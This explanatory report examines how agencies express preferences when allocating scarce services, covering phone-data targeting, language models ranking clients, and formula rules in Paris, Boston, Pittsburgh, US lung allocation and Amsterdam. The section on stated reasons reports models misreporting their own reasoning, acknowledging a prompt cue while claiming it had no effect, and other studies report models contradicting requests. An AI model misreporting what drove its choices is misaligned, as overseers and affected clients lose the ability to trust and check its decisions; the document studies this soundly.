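| Trying to register | 35–46% of eligible voters |
| Completing the registration | 72% of those who tried |
| Being selected by the algorithm | 47% of the poorest subscribers |

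The same people often fail several requirements, so multiplying the percentages would overstate the total loss. Phone ownership also understates access, since 77% of rural households had at least one phone and several people could register on the same device. But a weight in the formula could influence only the last row. Helping isolated people register, which took four attempts on average, might have done more for them than the weight.

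Novissi paid people through their phones, so those without access to one would have missed out under any method of selection. If a service can reach people in other ways, the agency has to decide where to rank those without phone records. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) tested ranking them first and ranking them last, using data from an Afghan programme for "ultra-poor" households. Among 535 households with matching phone records, the phone method identified 42% of the ultra-poor, almost as many as a ranking by consumption (45%) or by assets (49%). But only 72% of ultra-poor households owned a phone, compared with 88% of the others.

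When the team ranked households without phones last, the phone-based method was only marginally better than choosing at random. When the team ranked them first, the method had a 68% chance of placing a randomly chosen ultra-poor household above a randomly chosen household that was not ultra-poor, close to the 72% for a ranking by assets. But about 16% of households had no phone, and the simulated programme had places for only 5.5%. Ranking households without phones first therefore gives them every place, and the phone records are never used to choose anyone. Since ranking them last excludes them all, a decision about missing data becomes a targeting rule either way, even though the formula contains no explicit bonus for either group.

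The favourable 68% does not show this, because it averages over every possible capacity. By the study's figures, only about a tenth of the households without phones were ultra-poor, so most places would go to households that were not. Aiken and colleagues add that ranking households without phones first may be unsuitable where phone ownership is a weaker sign of wealth, or where people can hide that they own a phone.

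Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, studied a cash programme in southern Bangladesh, where only 4% of surveyed households had no phone. These households were not poorer than the rest. They consumed the equivalent of $6.49 per person a day on average, against $6.15 for households with phones, so giving them priority would have helped few of the poorest. The team instead ranked households without phones last, even though, among phone owners, the model was more likely to select households that made few calls and sent few texts.

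The Bangladeshi study also compared the phone method with two traditional ones. The programme had places for 21% of households, so a random draw would have identified 21% of the poorest. The phone method identified 32%, a formula based on a household survey identified 52%, and meetings at which residents ranked their neighbours identified 26%. However, the study defined the poorest by consumption, whereas the residents ranked households by "socio-economic status" and were more likely to select widows and widowers. They may have known about hardships that the consumption survey missed, or they may have had a different idea of who deserved help. Part of what the study counts as error may therefore be a disagreement about what "poor" means.

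Surveying every household costs money that could otherwise go to people in need. The survey method cost about $1.25 per household in Bangladesh and typically costs around $4 elsewhere, while adding another household to the phone method costs almost nothing. Aiken and colleagues calculate that, at the typical survey cost, the phone method would do more good overall in Bangladesh if a programme had less than about $15 to spend per household screened. This is the strongest case for using phone records, because a rough ranking can be better than an accurate one if it leaves more money for payments. Overlapping teams of the same researchers worked on all four phone studies and helped design Togo's system, but they report the method's failures in detail.

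*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) treats collecting missing records as part of the same budget decision as making payments. In its hypothetical cash programme in Ethiopia, a model predicts poverty from short household surveys. The administrators can spend money on paying more households, making larger payments, or surveying households that the model cannot yet rank. An official who wants to favour people who are hard to reach may help them more by paying for more surveys than by giving them any weight in the formula.

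## What happens when the language model itself picks who is served?

A formula can only use what an agency has recorded as data, while a language model can also read a caseworker's note that a client borrows her neighbour's phone or has stopped opening letters. An official could therefore give the model the files and the instruction "slightly favour people who are hard to reach", and let it pick the clients without a reward function. The official never specifies exactly how much the preference should count, so its strength can only be inferred from which clients the model picks.

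### Ranking households for housing

In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had language models rank people who sought homelessness services in St. Louis, without asking the models to favour any group. They used questionnaires from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. Because models are unreliable at ordering a long list in one go, the researchers showed each model two households at a time and asked which should get transitional housing, a scarce longer-term programme. They did this for about 40% of all possible pairs, combined the answers into a ranking, and repeated the procedure.

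The two rankings from the same model often had little in common. Their correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.13 to 0.25 for a Llama model and 0.03 to 0.48 for a DeepSeek model. The rankings were also almost unrelated to the two vulnerability scores that St. Louis uses, with correlations between −0.20 and 0.22. Critics consider the better known of these scores biased and too simple, so a ranking that differs from it is not necessarily wrong. The local system puts the most vulnerable first. The prompt mentioned household need but did not include an instruction to do the same.

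The team also compared the rankings with which households had received intensive help. Among single adults, the better-known official score ranked a recipient above a non-recipient 69% of the time, compared with 62% for Llama and 51 to 52% for DeepSeek, where 50% is chance. For families and young people, no ranking from a model or an official score did better than 57%. Caseworkers' decisions are hard to predict by any method because they depend on the caseworkers' own judgement and on what housing is available.

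Both models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, because the records were confidential and had to stay on the team's own computers. The team also tested eight other models, most of them larger, on ten published pairs of households. These models usually gave the same answer when asked about the same pair again, so larger models may produce steadier rankings. But when the models saw only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the household at higher risk and the other seven favoured the one at lower risk. Switching models could therefore reverse an agency's priorities even if its instructions stayed the same.

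In a follow-up, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, looked for contradictions within a single run, such as a model placing A before B, B before C, and C before A. For a long list, their measure of consistency is approximately

consistency = 1 − 4 × (share of all groups of three that contain such a circle)

Coin tosses would produce a circle in about a quarter of the groups and score close to 0. The team tested three small models on the St. Louis records and on emergency patients. In all four datasets, Llama's rankings had the fewest contradictions and Qwen's changed least between runs, but Qwen's had the most contradictions in three of them. An agency that only checked whether a ranking could be repeated would choose Qwen and miss the contradictions. Neither check can detect a model that is biased in the same way every time.

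Combining many comparisons can also magnify a slight preference. Suppose that 1,000 people have equal need and half of them belong to the named group. When the model compares a member with a non-member, it picks the member 55% of the time. If the agency has the model compare every pair and ranks people by wins, members average about 525 wins and the others about 475. Chance typically moves a person's total by about 16, so practically all of the first 100 places go to the named group. With 100 people and ten places, members would still get almost nine. Real differences in need would reduce the effect, as they do with a points bonus.

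### Changing the name and keeping the need

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested whether models treat people differently when their need is the same. Fourteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, read 600 invented requests for help with medical costs, rent or education. The applicants' names signalled race and sex. The models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several together, or divided $10,000 among them.

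The direction of the bias depended on the task. When the models rated applicants individually, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants scored 0.05 to 0.09 points higher than white applicants. When the models ranked applicants, Asian applicants placed 0.07 positions lower than white applicants, and Black applicants placed the same as white applicants. These differences are tiny, but they help explain why earlier studies of the same models reached opposite conclusions.

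When models divided money, the result depended on how obvious the comparison was:

| Difference between applicants | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Race, with otherwise identical requests | $36 |
| Race, with different stories | $121 |
| Sex, with otherwise identical requests | $25 |
| Sex, with different stories | $102 |
| Hardship from outside causes or from the applicant's own choice | $469 |

When only the names differed by race, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the stories differed too, it split the money equally in only 2% of cases. An agency that tests a model by swapping names on identical files would therefore get an overly reassuring result. Some of the increase in the gap may be noise, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, and varied stories make gaps less certain. Even a $121 gap is only about 5% of the average share when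 four applicants divide $10,000.

The cause of the hardship mattered much more. Models gave less to people who had quit a job than to people who had been laid off, and even less when the cause was stigmatised, such as drinking. An official who asks for a slight preference for hard-to-reach people would be adding it to this larger preference, which nobody requested. Someone who misses appointments because of drinking could gain less from the official's preference than they lose from the model's.

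Lukk did not vary income or housing status. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) comes somewhat closer, testing advice on pay and prices in India by caste, disability and whether someone lives in a city or a village. Across nine models, changing only the person's identity changed the recommended figure by 20.2% on average. Much of this variation was inconsistent. For DeepSeek V3.2, the order of the groups under one wording of an English question was almost unrelated to their order under another, with an average correlation of 0.03. Other differences were more regular. Several models gave lower figures for people with an intellectual disability and often suggested lower prices for customers from villages. An agency would need to test for both arbitrary and consistent differences, since either can just as easily deny someone a place.

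### Principles that depend on the question

Lukk's models penalised people for causing their own hardship, but *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* found almost the opposite when models allocated a kidney. The study covered 12 models in 19 configurations, with ten sessions per condition. Two patients needed the kidney, and one had drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs but had since stopped. Among human participants, 67.6% gave the kidney to the other patient. Models that reasoned step by step before answering did so 9.4% of the time, compared with 24.7% for models that did not. Most of the remaining answers were to decide at random.

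The models did consider people responsible for such behaviour, rating that responsibility 4.43 out of 5 on average in a related scenario where humans averaged 4.42. But they rated it unfair to allocate a kidney on that basis. Most models still chose a random draw when the team reworded the option as flipping a coin or leaving it to chance.

The two studies are compatible if the principle a model follows depends on how an agency presents the choice. The kidney question included the option of a random draw and explicitly mentioned the patient's behaviour. Lukk's applicants instead mentioned the cause of their hardship in the middle of a story, and some were still drinking. Changing the treatment could also change the result, even with the kidney study's method. Without step-by-step reasoning, Claude Haiku chose at random in every kidney and lung cancer case, but favoured the patient who had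 never smoked in 85% of hip replacement cases. The hip scenario included the fact that smoking complicates recovery, which is a medical reason to consider smoking history.

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 150 people on identical questions about dividing ten items among four pirates. Each model gave about 1,500 answers, and 55 to 67% of them matched the corresponding person's answer. A perfect match was impossible because people disagreed with one another. Most models were stricter than people and often rejected a share if another pirate had a better one.

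In a scenario about pirates' shares, the wording of the question changed the answers of both people and models. People accepted their share 73% of the time when asked whether it was acceptable, but kept it only 31% of the time when asked whether they wanted to swap. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 25% to 46%. Han and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of three models and found that the standard of fairness it mentioned mostly depended on the question. The pirates judged their own shares and need was not a factor, so the percentages don't apply to a waiting list. But an agency should not assume that "who needs this most?" and "who should go first?" will produce the same list.

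### Asking a model to favour a group

*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing test of a soft preference. Models from five families chose which of two groups to save from death. The groups differed in size and in one trait, such as being poor or rich. The team then added a short cue favouring one group, such as "I personally would prefer to save" that group, and repeated the test with the cue favouring the other.

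These cues changed how often models chose a group by 15 percentage points on average, while repeating the test changed it by 1.1. Of the statistically significant effects, 17.7% went against the request, rising to 75% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. If a model already leaned towards one group, requests to favour the other group backfired twice as often as requests that agreed with the lean. An official trying to correct a model's bias would be making a request against its lean. In their written reasoning, models often described the request as discriminatory, which may be why some overcorrected.

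Switching on reasoning more than tripled the effect of including three examples of past choices in the prompt, while it reduced the effect of appeals to the user's wishes or feelings by about two thirds. An agency that pastes a few old decisions into the prompt to show the format could therefore introduce a strong preference by accident.

How strongly a request affects the model also depends on its phrasing. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that natural ways of asking a model to emphasise the same values differed about twofold in their effect. The study's alternative is to adjust the model's internal activity by a chosen amount. This puts a number on the strength of the adjustment, but an official still can't tell from it how many places will go to different people.

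No published experiment appears to have asked a model to choose among the same clients under no preference, a slight preference and a strong one. Blandfort and colleagues varied the direction and type of the request but not its degree, and Tabach's study of degree words was about working time. Such an experiment could have each model choose from the same few hundred realistic files, with a fixed capacity. The instructions would state no preference, mention the group neutrally, or tell the model to "slightly favour" or "strongly favour" it, with several phrasings of each.

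The researchers would record the named group's share served and any unintended shift. They would also vary need within pairs of files to find how much greater a non-member's need must be before the model picks both people equally often. An official could then compare the size of the preference with a points bonus. Experienced caseworkers should do the same task, because nobody knows how much preference they give a group when told to favor it "slightly". The experiment would need about 1,600 independent choices per instruction to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 55%. Repeated choices about the same pair would not count as independent.

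### Asking a model to be fair

Telling the model to ignore race or sex may not prevent unwanted differences, according to evidence that comes mostly from hiring and admissions. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) examines two small models with large biases. One admitted 26% more white than Black applicants, and the other hired 60% more Asian than white applicants. Several ways of prompting the models to be fair all failed.

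In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) note that simple instructions eliminated bias in earlier, simpler tests, but they found that similar prompts failed once they added realistic details about the job. Where bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, so an agency that looked only for discrimination against minorities would have missed it.

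Both hiring studies had more success by changing the model's internal representation of race or sex. Karvonen and Marks reduced the bias to below 2.5% in every scenario. Nguyen and Tan reduced one model's bias by 37 to 57%, but found only limited evidence that the method works on other tasks and prompt formats. An agency that uses a commercial model over the internet normally cannot make such changes.

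To apply a slight preference, a model must give a trait only a little weight, which takes more precision than ignoring it. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) tested prompts explaining that treating groups fairly doesn't always mean treating them the same. These prompts did not make models better at recognising when a difference between groups should matter.

The wording of a prompt can also change how a model treats groups, even when it gives no instruction about fairness. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), inclusive language in a job advert led most models to score non-white candidates above white ones, by up to 2.03 points. One model, Mistral, scored non-white candidates 1.27 points lower when the advert used language associated with "cultural fit". A charity's mission statement, pasted into a prompt as background, might have a similar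 effect.

### What a stated reason shows

A model can write a reason for every choice, but these reasons may not make up for the missing formula, because they may misreport what influenced the choice. Blandfort and colleagues asked models, after a choice, whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them and whether it had. In 78% of the trials from conditions where a cue had significantly backfired, the model correctly identified the cue but said it had made no difference.

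That doesn't mean 78% of the answers were false, because if a cue lowers the rate of choosing a group from 50% to 35%, most of the individual choices would have been the same without it, and no one can tell which ones changed. But a reader couldn't have told from the answers that the cue was affecting the overall pattern. How often the answers acknowledged the influence also varied by model. In DeepSeek's few backfires on the life-saving task, 92% of the answers did.

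Reasoning written before the answer is somewhat more informative. In the kidney study, most models that held a patient responsible but still chose a random draw first wrote that equal treatment should come before responsibility. Rewording the random option made little difference to the choices, which supports this account. Without such tests, the reasoning would show only that the model had produced an argument that fits its answer.

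When the model states a reason for its choice, a caseworker can check the facts in it against the client's file, and the client can dispute them. But the reason does not show whether the model would treat the next person the same way. To find out, the agency has to change one fact in a file, rerun the model many times and compare the choices.

### A readable rule or a reading of the file

A reward function is a rule that people can read. If it gives the named group a weight of 1.25, every member gets that weight, and anyone with the data can calculate who would have been served with a weight of 1.1. The rule may still not be sensible, as Gemini's bonus for Gujarati speakers showed, but someone reading the formula could find that mistake. When the model selects people directly, an agency can store the prompt and every answer and still not know how much the preference affected the choices.

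An advantage of direct selection is that it can respond to circumstances that formulas leave out. In the kidney study, models without step-by-step reasoning favoured the patient with the healthier past in 37% of cases when the other patient had known the risks, but in only 13% when that patient had no access to the information. Few databases would record such a fact. The health service should decide whether it affects who gets a kidney, but the models let it affect their choices without being asked to.

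An agency can also divide the work between the model and a formula. The model could read each file and record whether the client has a reliable way to receive calls, quoting the passage it relied on. A caseworker could check that passage against the file. The formula could then give the model's answer a fixed weight that the official chooses.

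## What happened when public programmes added a preference by formula?

An official who personally chooses the weight in a formula, and even publishes it, can still misjudge its effects. Programmes in Paris, Boston, Pittsburgh and Amsterdam, and the US system for allocating donor lungs, applied such formulas to real people without a language model. Simulations leave out people changing their choices, complaining to a member of parliament or failing to turn up for treatment.

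### Paris: a bonus larger than the differences in marks

Since 2008, a program called Affelnet has assigned Parisian pupils to public lycées, the schools they enter at about 15. Families rank the lycées they want, and each lycée takes the applicants with the most points until it is full. The education authority wanted more social mixing, so it added a bonus for pupils on means-tested scholarships, about 17% of the year group. In 2016, Fack and Grenet, in *Mixité sociale et scolaire dans les lycées parisiens*, set out the formula:

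| Component | Points |
|---|---|
| Living in the lycée's district (one of four) | 600 |
| School marks | Up to 600 |
| Scholarship | 300 |

On paper, the bonus is worth half the marks scale, so an excellent pupil without a scholarship should still beat a mediocre one who has it. But hardly anyone's marks came out near zero. The authority first converted the mark in each subject to

10 × ((mark − average) / standard deviation + 10)

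where the standard deviation measures how widely the marks spread. An average pupil gets 100 in every subject, a pupil two standard deviations above average gets 120, and one equally far below gets 80. The authority then rescaled the totals so that the best pupil in Paris had 600 points. If that pupil was two standard deviations above average in everything, the average pupil had 500 points and a very weak one 400. Most pupils therefore lay within about 200 points of one another, and a bonus of 300 was worth roughly six standard deviations. This meets the condition for exclusion at any lycée where enough scholarship pupils apply. Fack and Grenet write that the bonus "mechanically" put its holders ahead of most other pupils in their district.

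Across the city, the result looked much like what the authority had wanted. Fack and Grenet reran the 2012 assignment with and without the bonus, keeping families' choices fixed. Without the bonus, scholarship pupils' schoolmates would have ranked 7.5 percentile points lower in the end-of-middle-school exam than other pupils' schoolmates. The bonus narrowed that gap to 1.3 points and cut social segregation between lycées by almost 20%. Charousset and Grenet (2023), in *La réforme d'Affelnet-lycée à Paris*, report that scholarship pupils' share of the intake at the 14 most privileged lycées rose from 5% in 2007 to 20% in 2020.

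At the Lycée Turgot in central Paris, the same rule had a very different effect. In 2016, 83% of the pupils entering the school held scholarships, according to Le Monde's *A Paris, un «bonus ZEP» pour entrer au lycée* (2018). That July, Claude Goasguen, a conservative member of parliament for Paris, complained to the education minister in *Question écrite n° 97847* (2016). He put the share at 80% and objected that pupils averaging 14 out of 20 could not get in. He also argued, with some justification in Turgot's case, that the policy was producing the opposite of social mixing.

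A bonus can do this at one school while the citywide figures improve, because its effect depends on which schools applicants choose. The eastern district had about 4,000 pupils in 2012, of whom roughly 800 held scholarships. If 200 of them put the same lycée first, and it has 250 places, they fill four fifths of it. Those 200 are 5% of the district's pupils, so the change would barely affect the average across all its lycées.

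### From points to reserved places

In 2017, Académie de Paris, the education authority, replaced the bonus with a reserve of places at each lycée, based on the proportion of scholarship pupils in the city's public middle schools. It still expressed the scholarship preference in points, but the number of points stopped mattering, as it tells families on its website. The effect is visible in the 2020 intake, in which the share of scholarship pupils was between 23.0% and 24.6% at 11 of the 13 lycées with published figures.

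The other two were Henri Bergson, with 60.0%, and Victor Duruy, with 8.8%. The reserve presumably had little influence at either school. It cannot fill places that scholarship pupils don't apply for, or bring in other pupils if few of them want to attend. The authority says many reserved places in the privileged south and west of the city stay empty because scholarship pupils don't apply for them.

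The reserve helped some poor pupils more than others. Christophe Kerrero, who then headed the authority, said in Acteurs publics' *L'enjeu n'est pas de s'attaquer à l'élite, mais de l'élargir* (2021) that the reserved places at sought-after lycées had gone to the "best" scholarship pupils. Social mixing had improved, but the pupils in these schools still had similar marks. Pupils from equally poor families who had never applied for a scholarship got nothing from either version. Fack and Grenet mention lack of information and complicated paperwork as reasons eligible families don't apply.

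Paris also tried a slight preference. In 2018, it offered 480 points to pupils without a scholarship who had spent all four years at a middle school in a deprived area, compared with a nominal 4,800 points for the scholarship bonus. Officials called the new bonus a *coup de pouce*, a helping hand, and tested it beforehand by rerunning the previous year's assignment with the bonus added. Of the roughly 12,000 pupils moving up, about 900 would have done slightly better, and 200 of those would have got their first choice. A parents' federation objected that a pupil with only one or two years at such a school would get nothing. That criticism is fair, but the test did at least show officials how many pupils the bonus was likely to help.

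In 2021, the authority redesigned the whole formula. Each middle school now has its own list of five lycées less than 25 minutes away.

| Component | Points |
|---|---|
| One of the five listed lycées | 32,640 |
| Other lycées within 40 minutes | 17,760 |
| All other lycées in Paris | 16,800 |
| Marks | Up to 9,600 |
| Middle school's social index below 106.1 | 1,200 |
| Middle school's social index from 106.1 to 124 | 600 |

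The social index summarises the occupations of parents at a middle school, so the new bonus goes to every pupil there, including the better-off ones. Scholarship pupils keep their reserved places. A pupil applying to a listed lycée has 14,880 points more than one applying from the next zone. Marks and social bonuses together cannot make up that difference, so no bonus can put an outsider ahead of a local pupil. The difference between the two outer zones is only 960 points, which a bonus of 1,200 exceeds.

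Social segregation between the public lycées fell by 39% from 2019 to 2022, from 0.111 to 0.068 on an index. Charousset and Grenet reran the assignments without the new bonus and attribute between a third and a half of the improvement to it, which would be a fall of roughly 13 to 20%. The new catchment areas account for the rest. This assumes that families would have made the same choices without the bonus, which is doubtful because people who know the points can adapt to them. In the first two years, the researchers found no sign of the move to private schools that critics had feared.

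At Henri Bergson, the share of scholarship pupils fell from 60% to 39% in the first year of the redesign. The authority has kept adjusting the bonus, and by March 2026 it had four levels (0, 400, 800 and 1,200 points), which Académie de Paris (2026) describes as more gradual. Pupils whose middle school moves just past a threshold now lose 400 points instead of 600.

### Boston: a reserve that came to almost nothing

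Paris replaced points with reserved places, but a reserve can also fail to give the advantage it appears to offer. Boston gave children priority for half of the seats at schools within walking distance of their homes and left the other half open to everyone. Parents could reasonably see this as a compromise between neighbourhood schools and free choice. Within each half, a lottery number decided between children with equal priority.

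The outcome depended on which half of the seats the computer filled first. Suppose a school has 100 seats, half of them reserved for the walk zone, and gets 100 applicants from the walk zone and 100 from elsewhere. If the computer fills the reserved seats first, they go to the 50 walk-zone children with the best lottery numbers. The other 50 then compete for the open seats, but they have the worst numbers in their group, so practically all the open seats go to children from elsewhere. The school ends up with about 50 children from each group, as it would in a plain lottery.

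If the computer starts with the open seats, each group can expect 25 of them. The 50 reserved seats then go to walk-zone children, who end up with 75. Walk-zone children still have priority for half of the seats, but the preference is now substantial. Filling the reserved seats first would produce the same split only if the school reserved 75 seats.

Dur, Kominers and colleagues (2013) measured this with the city's data in *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston*. They calculated the outcomes with no neighbourhood priority and with priority for every seat. Reversing the order of processing, without changing any child's priority, covered almost three quarters of the difference between the two. The later journal version, *Reserve Design* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2018), shows that changing the order and changing the size of the reserve have similar effects in general.

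The researchers say the order of processing had unintentionally weakened the preference. Once the effect was public, Boston could have reversed the order, but it abandoned neighbourhood priority altogether in 2013. The written compromise had apparently satisfied people who wanted quite different things until they could see what it delivered.

Ordinary citizens would have been unlikely to find the problem by reading the rule. In *Reversing Reserves*, Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sonmez (2020) asked 1,013 people in an American survey panel to choose between reserve systems. Many misunderstood the systems, which can lead people to support a version that does little for their own group. Publishing a formula is therefore a weaker safeguard than it sounds, unless the agency also publishes how many places each group got and how many it would have got without the preference.

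### Pittsburgh: a preference stated as a chance

In the spring of 2020, hospitals had too little remdesivir, then one of the few drugs for COVID-19. Clinicians at the University of Pittsburgh and its hospital group, UPMC, set up a weighted lottery because they expected that a queue or doctors' discretion would favour privileged patients. In Healio's *Weighted 'lottery' increased access to remdesivir early in COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), the physician Douglas White said they wanted to create a central lottery that would promote both equity and population health, and to find out whether this was feasible.

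Anyone who met the clinical criteria could enter. Living in one of the most deprived areas and being an essential worker each raised a patient's chance by 25%. A patient likely to die within a year from an underlying condition had half the usual chance. The researchers reported that the drug reached patients more equitably as a result.

On a ranked list such as ARMMAN's, the effect of a ratio of 1.25 depends on how close the scores are. In a lottery, the same ratio raises a patient's 20% chance to 25%, regardless of other patients' scores.

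For a second scarce drug, Evusheld, UPMC published enough figures to check the arithmetic. The antibody protected people with weak immune systems, and the group had 450 doses. Becker's Hospital Review's *UPMC held an equity lottery for sparse COVID-19 drugs* reports that patients from disadvantaged neighbourhoods had their names entered twice. There were 1,800 of them among 10,834 entrants. Their expected shares are:

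| | 1,800 patients from disadvantaged areas | 9,034 other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Doses, plain lottery | 75 | 375 |
| Doses, names entered twice | 128 | 322 |
| Chance of a dose, plain lottery | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Chance of a dose, names entered twice | 7.1% | 3.6% |

It is debatable whether doubling someone's chance is a slight preference, but the people who chose it knew what they were choosing, and other patients' chances fell by only about half a percentage point. With only 45 doses, all the chances would have fallen to about a tenth, and the ratio would still have been two to one. With a points bonus, the ratio would typically have grown as doses became scarcer.

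The lottery had less influence on who was protected than these figures suggest. About 200,000 UPMC patients were eligible for Evusheld, but before the lottery the hospitals cut the list to the 10,834 with the weakest immune systems. There was a good medical reason for this cut, but it excluded about 95% of eligible patients, so the double entry made no difference to them.

Winning a dose in the draw also did not guarantee receiving it. Erin McCreary, the pharmacist who led the work, says in Business Journal Daily's *Study* that "Equitable allocation of a resource is not the same as equitable receipt". A patient who wins still has to hear about it, accept the injection and travel to a clinic, and people in deprived areas may find each of these harder. McCreary credits both the draw and hard work by staff with getting doses to the most disadvantaged patients. An agency that wants to favour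 people who are hard to reach should expect to need that staff work as well as a draw.

### Lungs: a correct score built on a faulty simulation

The American system for allocating donated lungs is the most elaborate attempt so far to express values as numerical weights. Until March 2023, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) offered lungs to one category of patients after another. It then replaced the categories with a single score for each patient. In its proposal, OPTN expected fewer deaths on the waiting list, fewer flights to collect organs, smaller differences between regions and better access for children.

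The network set the weights by asking patients, professionals and members of the public to compare these goals in pairs, and by simulating the effects of different weights. In the resulting 100-point score, urgency and expected survival after the transplant can each contribute up to 25 points. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, 2025) lists the other parts, which include blood type, height, immune sensitivity, age under 18, having donated an organ, and how easily the lungs can reach the patient. Blood type can contribute up to 5 points.

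The blood-type points were meant to offset a biological disadvantage. Patients with type O blood can accept lungs only from type O donors, but patients with other blood types can accept those lungs too. The old system dealt with this by generally offering lungs first to patients with the same blood type as the donor, while under the new score type O patients depended on their points.

A simplified example shows how much type O patients needed the points. Suppose half of 100 donors and half of the patients have type O blood, all patients are equally urgent, and patients of other types can use lungs from anyone. If blood type earns no points, the two groups share the 50 type O lungs equally, and patients of other types get the remaining 50. Type O patients therefore get 25 lungs and the others get 75.

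The designers did not see this in their results because their simulation did not screen for incompatible blood types. In the example, a simulation with that fault would give each group 50 of the 100 lungs, which looks fair without any points. *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type Rating Scale*, from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, explains that the real allocation system did screen correctly. The programmers had therefore implemented the score properly, but the number of points was wrong.

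A monitoring report that the network had scheduled for three months after the launch showed that the proportion of transplants going to type O patients had declined. In July 2023, the network traced the problem to the simulation. The network said that routine monitoring caught the error (Medical Xpress, 2024), and the official notice also mentions concerns from the transplant community (OPTN, 2023). After a special two-week public consultation, the network changed the blood-type points on 27 September 2023, just over six months after the launch.

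HRSA's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* found that transplant rates for type O patients rose after the correction, and that deaths on the waiting list had fallen overall since the new score began. Somebody who looked only at total deaths could therefore have called the launch a success without noticing that type O patients were at a disadvantage. Some of them presumably became sicker or died during the few months when the points were too low.

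The score is still contentious for other reasons. In February 2026, patient groups led by the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) formally asked the government to clarify recent policy actions on the score.

### Amsterdam: a correction that reversed on live cases

Amsterdam's Smart Check selected welfare applicants for unwanted investigations, which can involve home visits and demands for bank statements. The city hoped it would select fewer people than caseworkers did and be right more often. Smart Check was a machine-learning model trained on about 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application on 15 features, which did not include nationality, sex or age, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

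The city tested the first version on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results by nationality:

| First version of the model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
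| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, the model treated Dutch applicants worse, and by the others it treated non-Dutch applicants worse. When groups differ in how often their applications contain errors, no adjustment can equalise all of these measures. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that every group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. It published its reasoning, which few agencies do.

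To correct the bias, the data scientists reweighted the training cases. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western one. They did the opposite for applications that had not deserved investigation. Before the reweighting, applicants with a non-Western nationality had been almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. In the retest, that gap nearly disappeared.

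The city then ran the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The bias had reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than the caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. In November 2023, the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. The city estimates that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

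Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse Reports attributes the rise in investigations to the training data, in which more than half of the cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flag only about 7% of applicants. A threshold suited to the training cases would be far too low for ordinary applicants. The change in direction is harder to explain and may be partly due to chance. With equal numbers of men and women, a gap of 22% between the sexes would arise by chance about one time in five if a tenth of all applicants were wrongly flagged, and about one time in twenty if a fifth were.

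The correction also affected full-time parents, a group it was not meant to address. They were already more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants, and the reweighting widened that gap. The city had not checked whether applicants had children, and the journalists found the effect only because they asked for the figures. *Balancing Act* found the same kind of unintended shift among simulated mothers.

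The Amsterdam case differs in some ways from the allocation of a scarce service. A favoured group there gets fewer investigations, whereas a favoured group at a helpline gets more calls. Amsterdam's fixed threshold also let the number of people selected rise and fall, while a service with a set capacity would have selected the same number and only changed who they were. The case still shows the weakness of making a correction through training data. The data scientists never wrote down how many points a nationality was worth. They altered the examples, and the effect depended on what the model learned about 15 features that were only loosely connected with nationality. The size of the correction, and even its direction, could change when the applicants changed. Direct preference optimisation, which Kim and colleagues used to teach a small language model to write reward functions, also shapes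 preferences through examples, so an agency would have to check it on live cases in the same way.

After stopping the pilot, Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, who by the city's own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. The Dutch Algorithm Register's entry *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use. It still contains the claim, based on tests before the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

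### Why some preferences held and others did not

| Programme | How officials expressed the preference | Effect compared with the intention | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 2008 to 2016 | 300 points | Too strong at some lycées | After nine years |
| Paris, since 2021 | Reserve, plus up to 1,200 points | Roughly as intended | Minor adjustments |
| Boston | Priority for half the seats | Far too weak | Abandoned in 2013 |
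| Pittsburgh, Evusheld | Double the chance | As intended in the draw | None |
| US lungs | Points for blood type | Too weak for type O | After six months |
| Amsterdam | Reweighted training cases | Reversed | Stopped within the year |

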